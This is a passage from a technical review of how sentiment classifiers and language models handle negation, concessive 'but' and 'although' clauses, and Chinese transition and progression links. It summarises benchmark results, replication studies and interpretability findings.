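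The research models did better than the services on every negation test except the one with neutral sentences, although the services were commercial products and the models were fine-tuned on film reviews. BERT and RoBERTa differed widely on "but it wasn't", at 84.8% and 7.2%. Both were fine-tuned on the same reviews, so the difference probably comes from their earlier training on general text.

### The unfair neutral test

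BERT and RoBERTa appear to fail almost completely on sentences like "This aircraft is not private", but the test is unfair because they were fine-tuned on SST-2, which contains no neutral examples. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the model's probability for "positive" was between 1/3 and 2/3. Models with two labels seldom give probabilities in that range, because training pushes them towards 0 or 1.

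BERT failed on 94.6% of the plain neutral sentences and RoBERTa on 81.8%, though these contained no negation. Adding "not" raised the failure rate by only 3.8 percentage points for BERT and 13.6 for RoBERTa.

The three services do have a neutral label, so their results are informative. Amazon's failure rate rose from 4.8% on plain neutral sentences to 74.2% on negated ones, and Microsoft's rose from zero to 40.4%. "This is not an international flight" expresses no opinion, so the word "not" seems to have changed the label, presumably to negative.

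The 1/3 to 2/3 band affects the other tests too. BERT and RoBERTa pass with any probability for "positive" above 1/3 when the correct answer is "positive or neutral", but need a probability below 1/3 when it is "negative". This makes their results slightly too good on "not poor" and "but it wasn't", and slightly too bad on the Tuesday sentences.

### Artificial sentences and real text

On real SST-2 sentences that contain a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%, only about a point below their overall accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as proof that ordinary test sets hide the problem. A business that only wants to sort film reviews could equally conclude that the problem hardly matters, since reviewers rarely write sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

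A failure rate doesn't measure how often a construction occurs. Several of the CheckList tests use negated negative words, which may be rare. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) counted negations in several collections of reviews. In unfavourable reviews of scientific papers, a negation came before a positive word, as in "not convincing", about 20 times as often as before a negative one, as in "not bad". A classifier that treats "not" as a bad sign will therefore be right about most real reviews of this kind, even though it misreads sentences such as "The food is not poor."

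Sentences from one template are also very similar. A model that fails on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" will probably fail when "flight" replaces "plane". A failure rate of 100% over hundreds of such sentences is therefore closer to one observation than to hundreds.

Still, the weakness affects real sentences, as Hossain and colleagues found when they tested SST-2 sentences whose label depends on the negation. *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that a classifier's score on sentences with negation rose from 93.0 to 94.8 when it also received a version of each sentence reworded without the negation. The biggest gains came on sentences whose polarity depends on the negation, which suggests that the classifier had been misreading some of them.

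The team that ran Microsoft's service also thought the tests were useful. It already had its own test sets, including one for negation, and years of bug reports from customers. In a session of about five hours, its members thought of roughly 30 tests, and the group had time to implement about 20. These exposed many bugs that were new to the team, which planned to fix them. One tested negation without a negating word, as in "I wish it was good."

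Failures on the templates are therefore good evidence that a classifier lacks an ability, but the failure rate is a poor predictor of its error rate on a given collection of real text, and the two rates can differ greatly.

### Tests built from a language model's sentences

CheckList depends on the user thinking of the right construction to test. In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had a large language model write the sentences, then looked for failures.

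Zhao and colleagues gave LLaMA2 7B, a model from 2023, the first five words of sentences from film reviews and had it continue them, which produced 100,000 new sentences. The same model and the classifier under test then both labelled each sentence positive or negative. Zhao and colleagues gave human annotators the 10,000 sentences on which the two models' probabilities differed most. The annotators looked for patterns and used them to write templates for the final tests. They found 12 patterns for sentiment.

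Zhao and colleagues tested DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned on SST-2 and a large RoBERTa fine-tuned on 15 sentiment collections. The classifiers scored 91.0% and 92.4% on SST-2, respectively. The table gives their percentage accuracy on some of the templates. Both choose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| Sentence | Correct label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
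| This book is not nice. | negative | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| This book is not awful. | positive | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| I don't think this book is nice. | negative | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| I don't think this book is awful. | positive | 46.9 | 70.5 |
| I can't find anything nice to say about this book. | negative | 88.7 | 99.2 |
| I can't find anything awful to say about this book. | positive | 6.0 | 91.5 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't awful. | negative | 35.1 | 97.5 |
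| It isn't true that this book isn't nice. | positive | 0.0 | 76.9 |
| I thought this book was nice. I was wrong. | negative | 44.8 | 57.3 |
| I thought this book was awful. I was wrong. | positive | 2.8 | 10.2 |

Both models handle "not awful" almost perfectly. They have trouble when the negation is further from the word it negates or when there are two negations, and they nearly always do worse when the correct label is positive. This pattern is consistent with the models treating negating words as signs of negative sentiment and reversing polarity only in familiar phrases like "not awful".

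The test items with "I was wrong" contain no negating word, but that sentence cancels the opinion before it. RoBERTa got only 10.2% of them right when the first opinion was negative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training data contain more disappointed hopes than pleasant surprises because film critics write about them more often. They describe both models as highly accurate on "I thought this book was nice. I was wrong." However, their table shows accuracies of 44.8% and 57.3%, which are close to chance.

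Moving "I was wrong" to the front made the results worse, with RoBERTa correctly classifying 0.6% of the sentences with negative words and 10.9% of those with positive words.

In CheckList, a smaller RoBERTa failed on 7.2% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The larger one in the 2024 study failed on about 90% of sentences that mean nearly the same thing but end in "I was wrong". The comparison is rough because the two models had different training data and CheckList also accepted "neutral" as a correct answer. But it suggests that RoBERTa had learned the wording "but it wasn't" rather than the general idea that a speaker can take back an opinion.

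Annotators saw only sentences on which the classifier and LLaMA2 disagreed, so they would never have seen a construction that both models misread. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the classifiers often misread irony but could not write a template for it.

### Large language models and sentiment

*Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (2023) is the most direct test of negation and sentiment on a large language model. It compared a fine-tuned BERT with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, which was given only an instruction. In the restaurant and laptop tests, the models had to identify the polarity of one aspect, such as the service or the battery. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

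| Test | BERT, all sentences | BERT, with negation | ChatGPT, all sentences | ChatGPT, with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, whole sentence | 95.5 | 90.7 | 93.1 | 90.7 |
| Restaurants, one aspect | 83.9 | 70.9 | 83.9 | 79.7 |
| Laptops, one aspect | 77.9 | 60.3 | 76.4 | 72.7 |

ChatGPT and BERT tied on whole sentences, so ChatGPT's advantage under negation comes entirely from the questions about single aspects. On those questions, BERT lost 13 and 18 points on sentences with negation, while ChatGPT lost about 4. The larger model may help with sentences like "The food wasn't bad but the service was", where a model must work out which aspect the negation applies to. The SST-2 result is weaker evidence because many of the negations in that dataset don't affect the label.

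Nobody appears to have published a similar test of sentiment under negation on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) comes close, because it uses 400 real reviews with annotated negations. But it tests whether models can find the negation scope, not whether they get the polarity right. The other recent work on negation is about factual questions and logical inference.

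### Repeated answers to negated questions

In the early 2020s, larger language models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on negated questions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a test with questions such as "A beagle is not a type of _____?", where the choices are "dog" and "pigeon". Small models answered at random. Many larger ones scored below chance, apparently because they had learned that a beagle is a dog and answered as if "not" were absent.

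In October 2026 Yoon and colleagues tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions from six existing collections and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Each model answered the original question and the negated one separately. They kept only the cases in which the original answer was correct and counted how often the model gave the same answer to the negated question.

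The repetition rate ranged from 37% to 71% overall, with 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. Size helped in this test, where the repetition rate fell from 60.9% for the smallest of three versions of Google's Gemma 3 to 37.4% for the largest.

Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. This is odd, since someone sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to avoid saying "Madrid". Each model also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and it was especially likely to fail when one of these was the answer it had to avoid. Yoon and colleagues call this tendency negation bias.

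They explain these failures by following the effect of "not" through the network, mainly in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3:

1. The effect of "not" first reaches the words that name the type of answer, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers it reaches the last word of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.
2. There it shifts the model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever the question is. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.
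3. The shift weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens those that call for a city in general. Other parts promote a favourite city, such as Paris.

The model makes the old answer less likely and a standard substitute more likely, rather than using its knowledge that the answer is Madrid to rule Madrid out. If the shift is too weak, the model still gives the old answer. In one of the components that retrieve the answer, attention to a word like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

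In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report instead that models register negation, but often too weakly to reach the right answer. They tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and the same prompt without "not". The models preferred the right answer for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet adding "not" moved the models towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases.

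Zhou and colleagues blame attention in the later layers, which favours words that often occur together, like "amphibian" and "frog". When they blocked this attention, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They also found that the models represent "not gas" as a whole phrase, with a meaning something like "solid", and that this matters more than suppressing "gas".

The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. "Not gas" leaves only a couple of alternatives, which a model can represent directly, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city. Sentiment with two labels is more like the gas example, because "not positive" leaves only "negative". If Zhou and colleagues are right, polarity should be among the easier things for a model to reverse, but neither group tested this.

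### A training remedy

Yoon and colleagues also propose a way of training models to push harder against answers they are sure of. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, and the highest score usually wins. For each negated question they calculate new target scores by exaggerating the change that "not" already causes:

target score = original score + β × (negated score − original score)

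If β is 1, the target is what the model already does. The method raises β until another word beats the original answer by a set fraction of that answer's original lead, so it must raise β further when the model is more confident.

If "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, "Madrid" still wins. If the required margin is half the original lead of 4, "Paris" must end up 2 points ahead. With β = 2, "Madrid" drops to 10 + 2 × (−2) = 6 and "Paris" rises to 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, which is just enough. Training then moves the model towards these targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to questions without negation.

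They tried this on the same Gemma 3 model, using one collection of factual questions for training. The share of negated questions on which the model changed its answer rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on that collection and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five. Its average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share by about as much, but the model learned to give the same few substitute answers. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse when the original answer was itself the most common substitute.

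The remedy might not work for sentiment analysis, because the negation in these experiments is in the question, while in sentiment analysis it is in the text and the question stays the same. A model that answers "Madrid" to a strangely worded question could still classify "The food is not poor" correctly.

### Other tasks with negation

Some small models handle negation well when they only have to choose a label. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given some assumptions, with "did not" as the negation. Three models scored above 85% on all three tests, while the other four scored below 60% on one of them. Gemma 3 12B was among the top three, although it repeated its answer to 52.6% of Yoon and colleagues' negated questions. How well a model appears to handle negation can therefore depend on the task.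 Choosing among "true", "false" and "undetermined" is closer to sentiment classification than naming a city is, so the repetition rates probably make current models look worse at sentiment than they are.

The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same content differs greatly depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not". In *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024), GPT-4 recognised 78.3% of words with a negating prefix or suffix as negated, but correctly classified 99.4% of words without one. A sentiment test that used only "not" would miss errors on words like "unworthy".

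Some evidence suggests that large language models also treat negation as a bad sign, as older classifiers do. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell faithful statements from made-up ones. When the texts contained added negations, the models judged them made-up 21.0% more often and faithful 74.8% less often. The paper tested judgments of truth rather than sentiment, but a model with the same tendency when classifying sentiment would label "The food is not poor" negative.

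## Concession: film-review sentences of the form "A but B"

Unlike negation, which changes the polarity of the words in its scope, concession leaves the polarity of each half of a sentence unchanged, and the classifier must weight one half more than the other. Work on Chinese text calls this pattern a transition.

About 11% of the sentences in SST-2 have the form "A but B", enough for researchers to study the construction closely. They tried networks that follow a sentence's grammar, then a hand-written rule about "but", and then networks pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text.

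### Which clause decides

"But" usually marks the clause before it as granted and the clause after it as the speaker's point. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) describes concession as a relation in which one clause raises an expectation and the other denies it. In "the service was terrible, but the food was good", the first clause leads a listener to expect that the speaker won't go back. The second clause counters that expectation, so it is closer to the overall verdict.

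"Although", "though" and "despite" attach to the granted clause instead, and that clause can stand at either end of the sentence.

| Sentence | Clause that decides | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| The service was slow, but the food was good. | second | positive |
| The food was good, but the service was slow. | second | negative |
| Although the service was slow, the food was good. | second | positive |
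| The food was good, although the service was slow. | first | positive |

A program that always classifies a sentence by its ending gets the last row wrong. *Sentiment Analysis in Twitter with Lightweight Discourse Analysis* (Mukherjee and Bhattacharyya, 2012) describes a program for tweets that weights words according to the linking word. Every word starts with a weight of 1. The program raises the weight of words after "but", "however" or "yet" to 2, and also raises the weight of words before "although", "though" or "despite".

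With +3 for "good" and -5 for "terrible", a plain sum is -2 whichever clause comes first. Doubling the weight of words after "but" gives "The food was good, but the service was terrible" a score of 3 + 2 × (-5) = -7, and "The service was terrible, but the food was good" a score of -5 + 2 × 3 = +1. The program changes no weights for an "although" at the start of a sentence, because no words come before it, so "Although the service was terrible, the food was good" stays at -2.

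The rule has exceptions even when a program applies it correctly. In "nothing but praise", "but" means "except", and in "not only cheap but also reliable", the second half adds to the praise in the first. The favoured clause can also be too weak to outweigh the other, as in "The film is a disaster, but the popcorn was fresh".

The rule also doesn't help a classifier interpret the clause it favors. Mukherjee and Bhattacharyya give the example of an athlete who tried hard, "but still it was not good enough to win the match". Giving "good" and "win" extra weight makes the result worse unless the program also handles "not".

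### Phrase labels and a network that follows the grammar

SST made it possible to check whether a classifier labels each half of a concession correctly. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) started from 10,662 film-review excerpts that other researchers had collected, each with a single label. A parser split these into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases. Three people rated every phrase on a slider with 25 positions, and the researchers merged the ratings into five labels. The raters saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not influence them.

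In one example, a reviewer concedes that a film has "slow and repetitive parts" but finds "just enough spice to keep it interesting". The first half has a negative label, the second half has a positive one, and the whole sentence is positive.

Socher and colleagues also built a network to learn from these labels. It represents each word as a list of 25 to 35 numbers and combines the lists in the order the parser gives. For "not very good" it first combines "very" with "good" and then combines "not" with the result. If x is the two lists joined end to end, the combined list is

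tanh(xᵀVx + Wx)

where V and W are weights that the network learns and tanh squeezes each result into the range from -1 to 1. Wx adds up weighted contributions from the two parts. xᵀVx multiplies numbers from one part by numbers from the other, so the effect of "not" can depend on what follows it. An output layer then labels every phrase in the tree, up to the full sentence.

In classifying whole sentences as positive or negative, the tree-based network reached 85.4% accuracy, against 83.1% for a Naive Bayes model that counts pairs of neighbouring words. A much harder test, on concession, used 131 sentences of the form "X but Y" in which X and Y had different labels. A model passed only if it correctly classified X, Y and the phrase that joins "but" to Y. The tree-based network passed on 41% of the sentences, two simpler tree-based networks on 37% and 36%, and the word-pair model on 27%.

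These scores look poor partly because each sentence requires three correct answers. A model that labelled each phrase correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 42% of the sentences. The sample is also small, and the lead over the next best network is about five sentences.

The negation tests were even smaller. One used 21 positive sentences and their negated versions, in which, for example, "most compelling" became "least compelling". The tree-based network reversed its label correctly for 15 of the 21 (71.4%) and the word-pair model for four (19.0%). For negative sentences, Socher and colleagues required only that negation make the prediction less negative, because "not terrible" does not mean "good". The tree-based network did this 81.8% of the time and the word-pair model 27.3%, percentages that fit a set of 11 or 22 sentences.

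A later network did as well on SST without parse trees. Li, Luong and colleagues (2015), in *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?*, compared a stronger tree-based network with a BiLSTM that read words in their normal order, training each 20 times. Both averaged 86.7% accuracy with two labels. A third network, which split sentences at punctuation marks, read each piece separately and then combined them, averaged 86.9%.

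Li and colleagues use the concession "simple as the plot was, i still like it a lot" to illustrate why splitting a sentence into clauses helps. Training corrects a network by passing the error back from the end of the sentence. The error takes 12 steps to reach "simple", or eight if the network processes the two clauses separately. The differences in accuracy are too small to prove much, but they suggest that a parser helps with long sentences mainly by separating the clauses, which splitting at commas often does well enough.

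### A logic rule for "but"

In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) gave a simple convolutional network the rule about "but" directly. Such a network scans a sentence for informative groups of neighbouring words and keeps only the strongest match for each pattern. It doesn't record where the match occurred, so it can't distinguish clause A from clause B.

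The rule is that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the polarity of B. The network itself supplies that polarity, because the program also runs it on clause B alone. Let p(y) be the probability that the network gives label y for the whole sentence, and r(y) the probability it gives that label for clause B. The adjusted probability q(y) is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−C × (1 − r(y)))

The sign ∝ means that the program then rescales the results to add up to 1. C sets the strength of the rule, and Hu and colleagues used C = 6. For sentences without "but", r(y) is 1 for both labels, so nothing changes. Hu and colleagues call this adjustment "projection".

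Suppose a reviewer writes "The cast is superb, but the story goes nowhere". Because of "superb", the network gives the whole sentence a 0.7 probability of being positive, but it gives "the story goes nowhere" only 0.2.

1. For "positive", the product is 0.7 × exp(−6 × 0.8) = 0.0058.
2. For "negative", it is 0.3 × exp(−6 × 0.2) = 0.0904.
3. Rescaling gives a positive probability of 0.0058 / (0.0058 + 0.0904), or about 0.06.

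The label flips from positive to negative. This calculation uses a simple form of the rule that Hu and colleagues mention in a footnote. Their main version pulls r(y) towards the middle, to 0.6 and 0.9 here, and gives a probability of about 0.28, so the label still flips.

At this strength the rule can overturn a confident prediction. In the simple form, even a 95% positive prediction flips to negative if the network gives clause B less than about a 25% probability of being positive. Projection works well if the network classifies short clauses more accurately than long sentences, but it passes any error on clause B on to the whole sentence.

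Projection also requires the program to find the "but" and run the network a second time for each new sentence. Hu and colleagues therefore tried to train the rule into the network, a method they call distillation. During training, the network tries to match two targets at once:

loss = (1 − π) × error against the true label + π × error against the projected prediction

The share π starts at zero and grows during training, because the early projected predictions are poor. A network trained this way should be able to classify new sentences without the rule.

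Distillation seemed to work. On SST-2, the plain network scored 87.2%, projection alone 87.9%, distillation alone 88.8%, and both together 89.3%. Deleting everything before "but" gave only 87.3%.

### The same experiment with 100 random starts

A neural network begins training from random numbers, and these starting values affect its final accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) trained the plain convolutional network from 100 different random starts, using only sentence labels. Its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%, a spread of 3.7 points, which is more than twice the 1.6 points that distillation had appeared to add.

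They then ran Hu and colleagues' published code 100 times for each version of the network, with phrase labels as in the original.

| Version | Reported in 2016 | Average of 100 runs | Average on "but" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| With distillation | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| With projection | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| With both | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

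The averages reverse the original finding. Projection accounts for nearly all of the improvement, while distillation adds 0.3 points by itself and almost nothing on top of projection. The predictions follow the rule when a program applies it from outside, but the network hardly learns the rule from training to imitate those predictions.

Krishna and colleagues also fed ELMo's word representations into the same convolutional network and trained it on sentence labels only, again averaging 100 runs.

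| Version | All test sentences | "But" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85.98% | 78.69% |
| With distillation | 86.11% | 79.04% |
| With projection | 86.54% | 83.40% |
| With ELMo | 88.89% | 86.51% |
| With ELMo and projection | 88.96% | 87.20% |

The test set has about 210 "but" sentences, so the plain network misclassifies about 45 of them. Projection corrects ten of these, and ELMo corrects 16 without being given a rule about "but". ELMo corrects about 53 sentences in the whole test set, and 32 of those contain a "but" construction or a negation, although such sentences make up only 24.5% of the set. By the published percentages, more than a third of the "but" sentences also contain a negation.

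Adding the rule to ELMo produces no statistically significant gain. Krishna and colleagues found that projection moves ELMo's probabilities on "but" sentences about half as far as the plain network's (0.13 against 0.27 on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), so ELMo's predictions already mostly agree with the rule. After training, ELMo's representations are also more similar within each clause than across the "but". This suggests that the network separates the clauses, but does not show that it gives clause B more weight.

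ELMo's advantage over the rule depends on the training labels. The old network with projection and phrase labels has the highest score on "but" sentences in either table, 89.56%. Phrase labels probably help projection because they train the network to judge short pieces of text, and the rule relies on its judgment of clause B. Krishna and colleagues did not report ELMo with phrase labels, so the two methods can't be compared with those labels.

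*Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) still applies the rule in its simple form to train sentiment classifiers on labels from crowd workers.

### Sentences on which people disagree

Some apparent errors on concessions may come from sentences with no clear answer. To test this, Krishna and colleagues had nine people rate each of the 447 test sentences with a "but" construction or a negation as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1), and averaged the scores. At a threshold of 0.66, for example, a sentence counts as positive if its average is above 0.66, negative if below 0.34, and neutral otherwise. They excluded the neutral sentences before measuring accuracy.

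| Threshold | Neutral sentences | Opposite of the SST label | Plain network | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 15 | 81.32% | 87.56% |
| 0.66 | 70 | 4 | 83.54% | 90.00% |
| 0.75 | 95 | 2 | 84.54% | 91.31% |
| 0.90 | 234 | 0 | 87.55% | 93.14% |

The figure of 234 overstates how ambiguous the sentences are, because at the strictest threshold one opposing vote or two neutral votes out of nine make a sentence "neutral". The 70 sentences at 0.66, or 16%, are a better estimate of how many are truly in the middle. The rule labels one of them, "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious", as negative, but seven of the nine raters called it neutral, one positive and one negative.

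Sometimes the raters agreed with the rule rather than the SST label. One reviewer praises the "solid performances" of De Niro and McDormand but says the story sabotages their screen time. SST labels this sentence positive, and the raters gave it 0.28. Another reviewer finds *Son of the Bride* perhaps half an hour too long but full of "mystery and quietness". SST labels this one negative, and the raters gave it 0.83. A classifier that applied the rule correctly to either sentence would be marked wrong.

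Other sentences break the rule. A reviewer criticizes *Wasabi* at some length as "slight fare indeed", but adds that "it should go down smoothly enough with popcorn". SST labels the sentence positive, in line with the clause after "but", but the raters gave it 0.22, presumably because the concession at the end is so faint.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, a little over a third of the plain network's errors are due to disagreement. The network misclassifies about 89 of the 447 sentences. At the strictest threshold, 213 sentences remain, all with the same label in both studies, and the network misclassifies about 27 of them, or 12%. The other 62 errors fall on the 234 disputed sentences, an error rate of 27%. If the disputed sentences were as easy as the agreed ones, the network would make about 56 errors in total instead of 89. The same calculation gives nearly half for ELMo,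 because ELMo makes only about 15 errors on the agreed sentences.

This is an approximation, since disputed sentences may also be longer or harder to read for other reasons. Still, the plain network's 12% error rate on sentences with near-unanimous ratings seems to be a real weakness, and ELMo removes almost half of those errors. As classifiers improve, a growing share of the remaining errors will probably be on sentences whose correct label is partly a matter of taste.

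The rule's benefit on the 210 "but" sentences shrinks as the agreement threshold rises, and above 0.85 projection makes the average result worse. On the clearest sentences, the network apparently does better with the whole sentence than with clause B alone.

The crowd study also has weaknesses. To speed up the work, the researchers added seven unpaid contributors, including two of the paper's three authors. They collected no ratings for ordinary sentences, so the study can't establish whether concessions and negations divide readers more than other sentences do. Barnes and colleagues' finding that SST-style collections label mixed sentences inconsistently suggests that they might, but it also comes from hard cases.

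### Getting the whole and both halves right

A classifier can often label a concession correctly without interpreting it correctly, simply by responding to the stronger sentiment word, because that word is often in the clause that determines the overall sentiment. *SentiBERT* (Yin, Meng and Chang, 2020) therefore counted a sentence as correct only if the model got X, Y and "X but Y" all right, using sentences whose two halves had different polarities. With three labels, "Frenetic but not really funny" would require correct answers for "frenetic", "not really funny" and the whole sentence.

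Their model, SentiBERT, combines BERT with a parse tree. It represents each phrase in the tree as a weighted average of BERT's representations of the phrase's words, then adjusts the result using the representations of the phrase's two parts. The weights in both steps are learned. They train it on SST's phrase labels.

| Model | Whole and both halves right |
|---|---|
| BERT, averaging the words of each phrase | 26.1% |
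| BERT with a tree-based LSTM | 28.5% |
| BERT with a graph network | 29.4% |
| SentiBERT without the phrase-parts step | 29.8% |
| SentiBERT | 30.7% |

Adding grammatical structure to BERT improves its score by up to 4.6 points, but the best model still fails on more than two-thirds of the sentences. These models score above 92% on whole SST-2 sentences, so they often label a concession correctly while misjudging one of its parts. The gap between models was larger on phrases whose label differs from those of both parts, such as a neutral phrase that combines a compliment and a complaint. SentiBERT beat plain BERT by 15 points on these phrases.

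All of these scores are below the 41% that the tree-based network reached in 2013 on what seems to be nearly the same test. BERT is much more accurate on whole sentences, so the two studies must have chosen or labelled their sentences differently. Yin and colleagues do not report how many sentences they used, and the scores can only be compared within each study. Uncertain labels also lower the highest score a model can reach on this test, since one doubtful label out of three is enough for a model to fail despite sensible predictions.

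### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published the accuracy of a 2025 or 2026 language model on the "but" sentences of SST-2. In the closest sentiment result, Rajiv and colleagues found that current models mislabel some positive French reviews that mention a flaw, often after "mais" ("but").

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) came close to testing concession in *FLUKE*. They had GPT-4o make small changes to test sentences for six tasks, including sentiment analysis, and checked whether models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 switched between right and wrong answers. One set of changes added, replaced or removed linking words. But this set covers all kinds of linking words, from "and" to "after", with only about 100 edited examples per task, so it can't isolate the effect of "but" or "although". Across the tasks, negation affected the models most.

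*WUGNECTIVES* tests concession directly, though not through sentiment labels. Brubaker and colleagues used invented words so a model could not rely on facts it already knew. "Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are not leafy vegetables. With "although" in place of "because", the sentence implies that they are. The model answers yes or no, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

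Of 17 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, 13 scored at least five points above chance on words such as "because" and "therefore". On concessive words, all 17 were at chance, and they often fell below it when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. A model that treats "although" much like "because" would be expected to score below chance. Neither a model's size nor how often a linking word occurs in ordinary text explained the results. A model trained to reason step by step was the best of the 17 on the other types of linking word but no better than the others on concession.

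The invented words may partly explain the result. When the researchers replaced them with the names of real things, such as mangoes and kale, the larger models improved a great deal, though they improved least on concession.

Sentiment classification is an easier task. In "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", the speaker states the preference for wugs outright, so a classifier only has to give the main clause more weight than the "although" clause, without working out what the contrast implies about wugs. A model could therefore fail this test and still label "Although the service was slow, the food was good" correctly. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and the study does not show whether much larger ones have the same difficulty.

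## Transitive and progressive constructions

Transitivity describes whether and how strongly a clause presents an agent acting on an object. For example, "The waiter dropped the soup" is more transitive than "The soup fell". Progressive aspect is the verb form for an action under way, as in "The guest is complaining".

Studies of Chinese sentiment use "transition" and "progression", or similar English words, for links between clauses. A transition is a turn, as in "Although the room was small, it was quiet", so it largely coincides with concession. A progression is an escalation, as in "The room was not only small but also dirty". Each paper's examples show which sense it uses. *Learnable Conjunction Enhanced Model for Chinese Sentiment Analysis* (Zhao, Zan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates transition with 但是 ("but") and progression with 而且 ("moreover"). *Exploiting Discourse Relations for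 Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Wu and Qiu, 2012) translates the term for transition as "Contrast" and the term for progression as "Progression", and neither paper calls a turn "transitive".

Turns are the only one of these constructions for which researchers have measured an increase in classifier errors. For escalations, the evidence of error is a single misread review. Studies of progressive aspect and transitivity report correlations and readers' ratings, but nobody appears to have counted the sentences that a sentiment classifier misreads because of either.

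### How linked clauses combine

In a turn, as in any concession, one clause outweighs the other. In an escalation, both clauses have the same polarity and the second is stronger, so the whole sentence has that polarity too. Even a program that only adds up sentiment words should therefore label most escalations correctly.

*Analyses of the Association between Discourse Relation and Sentiment Polarity*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2013), provides figures for Chinese. The researchers sampled 7,638 sentences from web pages, each with two short clauses and exactly one linking expression from a dictionary of 808. Three native speakers labelled the polarity of each clause and of the whole sentence, and a majority vote decided each label. They also sorted the links into four classes. Turns belong to "Comparison", while escalations belong to "Expansion", which also includes plain additions, alternatives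 and examples.

| Class | Example of a link | Sentences | Clauses of opposite polarity | Whole sentence negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | although … but | 929 | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Contingency | because … then | 1,598 | 4.1% | 28.3% |
| Temporal | first … finally | 849 | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| Expansion | not only … also | 4,262 | 1.2% | 16.4% |

Opposite polarities are about thirty times as common in Comparison relations as in Expansion relations. Even so, most Comparison relations do not pair a positive clause with a negative one, because one or both clauses are often neutral.

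The second clause had the same polarity as the whole sentence in 92.5% of cases. That figure overstates how well the rule "trust the second clause" works, because in 43% of the sentences both clauses and the whole were neutral. By the published counts, about 504 sentences combined a positive clause with a negative one, and the whole followed the second clause in 403 of them, or 80%. The rule worked better when the negative clause came first (87%) than when the positive clause did (74%).

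Words with the same dictionary meaning can also signal different shifts in sentiment. Both 卻 and 但是 translate as "but". Of the 85 turns with 卻, 42% went from praise to complaint and 11% went the other way. For 但是, the shares were 41% and 25%, though of only 44 sentences. The annotators agreed only moderately about whole sentences (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no rule could match their labels perfectly. Huang and colleagues ran no classifier on the sentences, so their figures describe the correct labels but not which ones a classifier would miss.

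### Why "not only" traps negation rules

"The food was not only good but excellent" is strong praise. If "good" scores +3 and "excellent" scores +5, a plain sum gives +8. A rule that reverses every sentiment word within four words of "not" gives -8. A rule that moves each score four points towards the opposite pole gives -1 and +1, which add up to a neutral 0. Both negation rules therefore do worse on this sentence than a sum that ignores negation.

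This is an irrelevant negation, since "not" applies to "only" and denies that the food was *merely* good. Linguists call this sub-clausal negation because the negation covers less than the whole clause. In *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) show that the meaning depends on the neighbouring word. If "not only Ed approved" of a plan, Ed approved of it, but if "not even Ed approved", he didn't. They wrote 258 pairs of sentences to test whether models interpret such wording correctly, and found that these were harder for the models than earlier negation tests. The task was inference, so the result does not give an error rate for sentiment.

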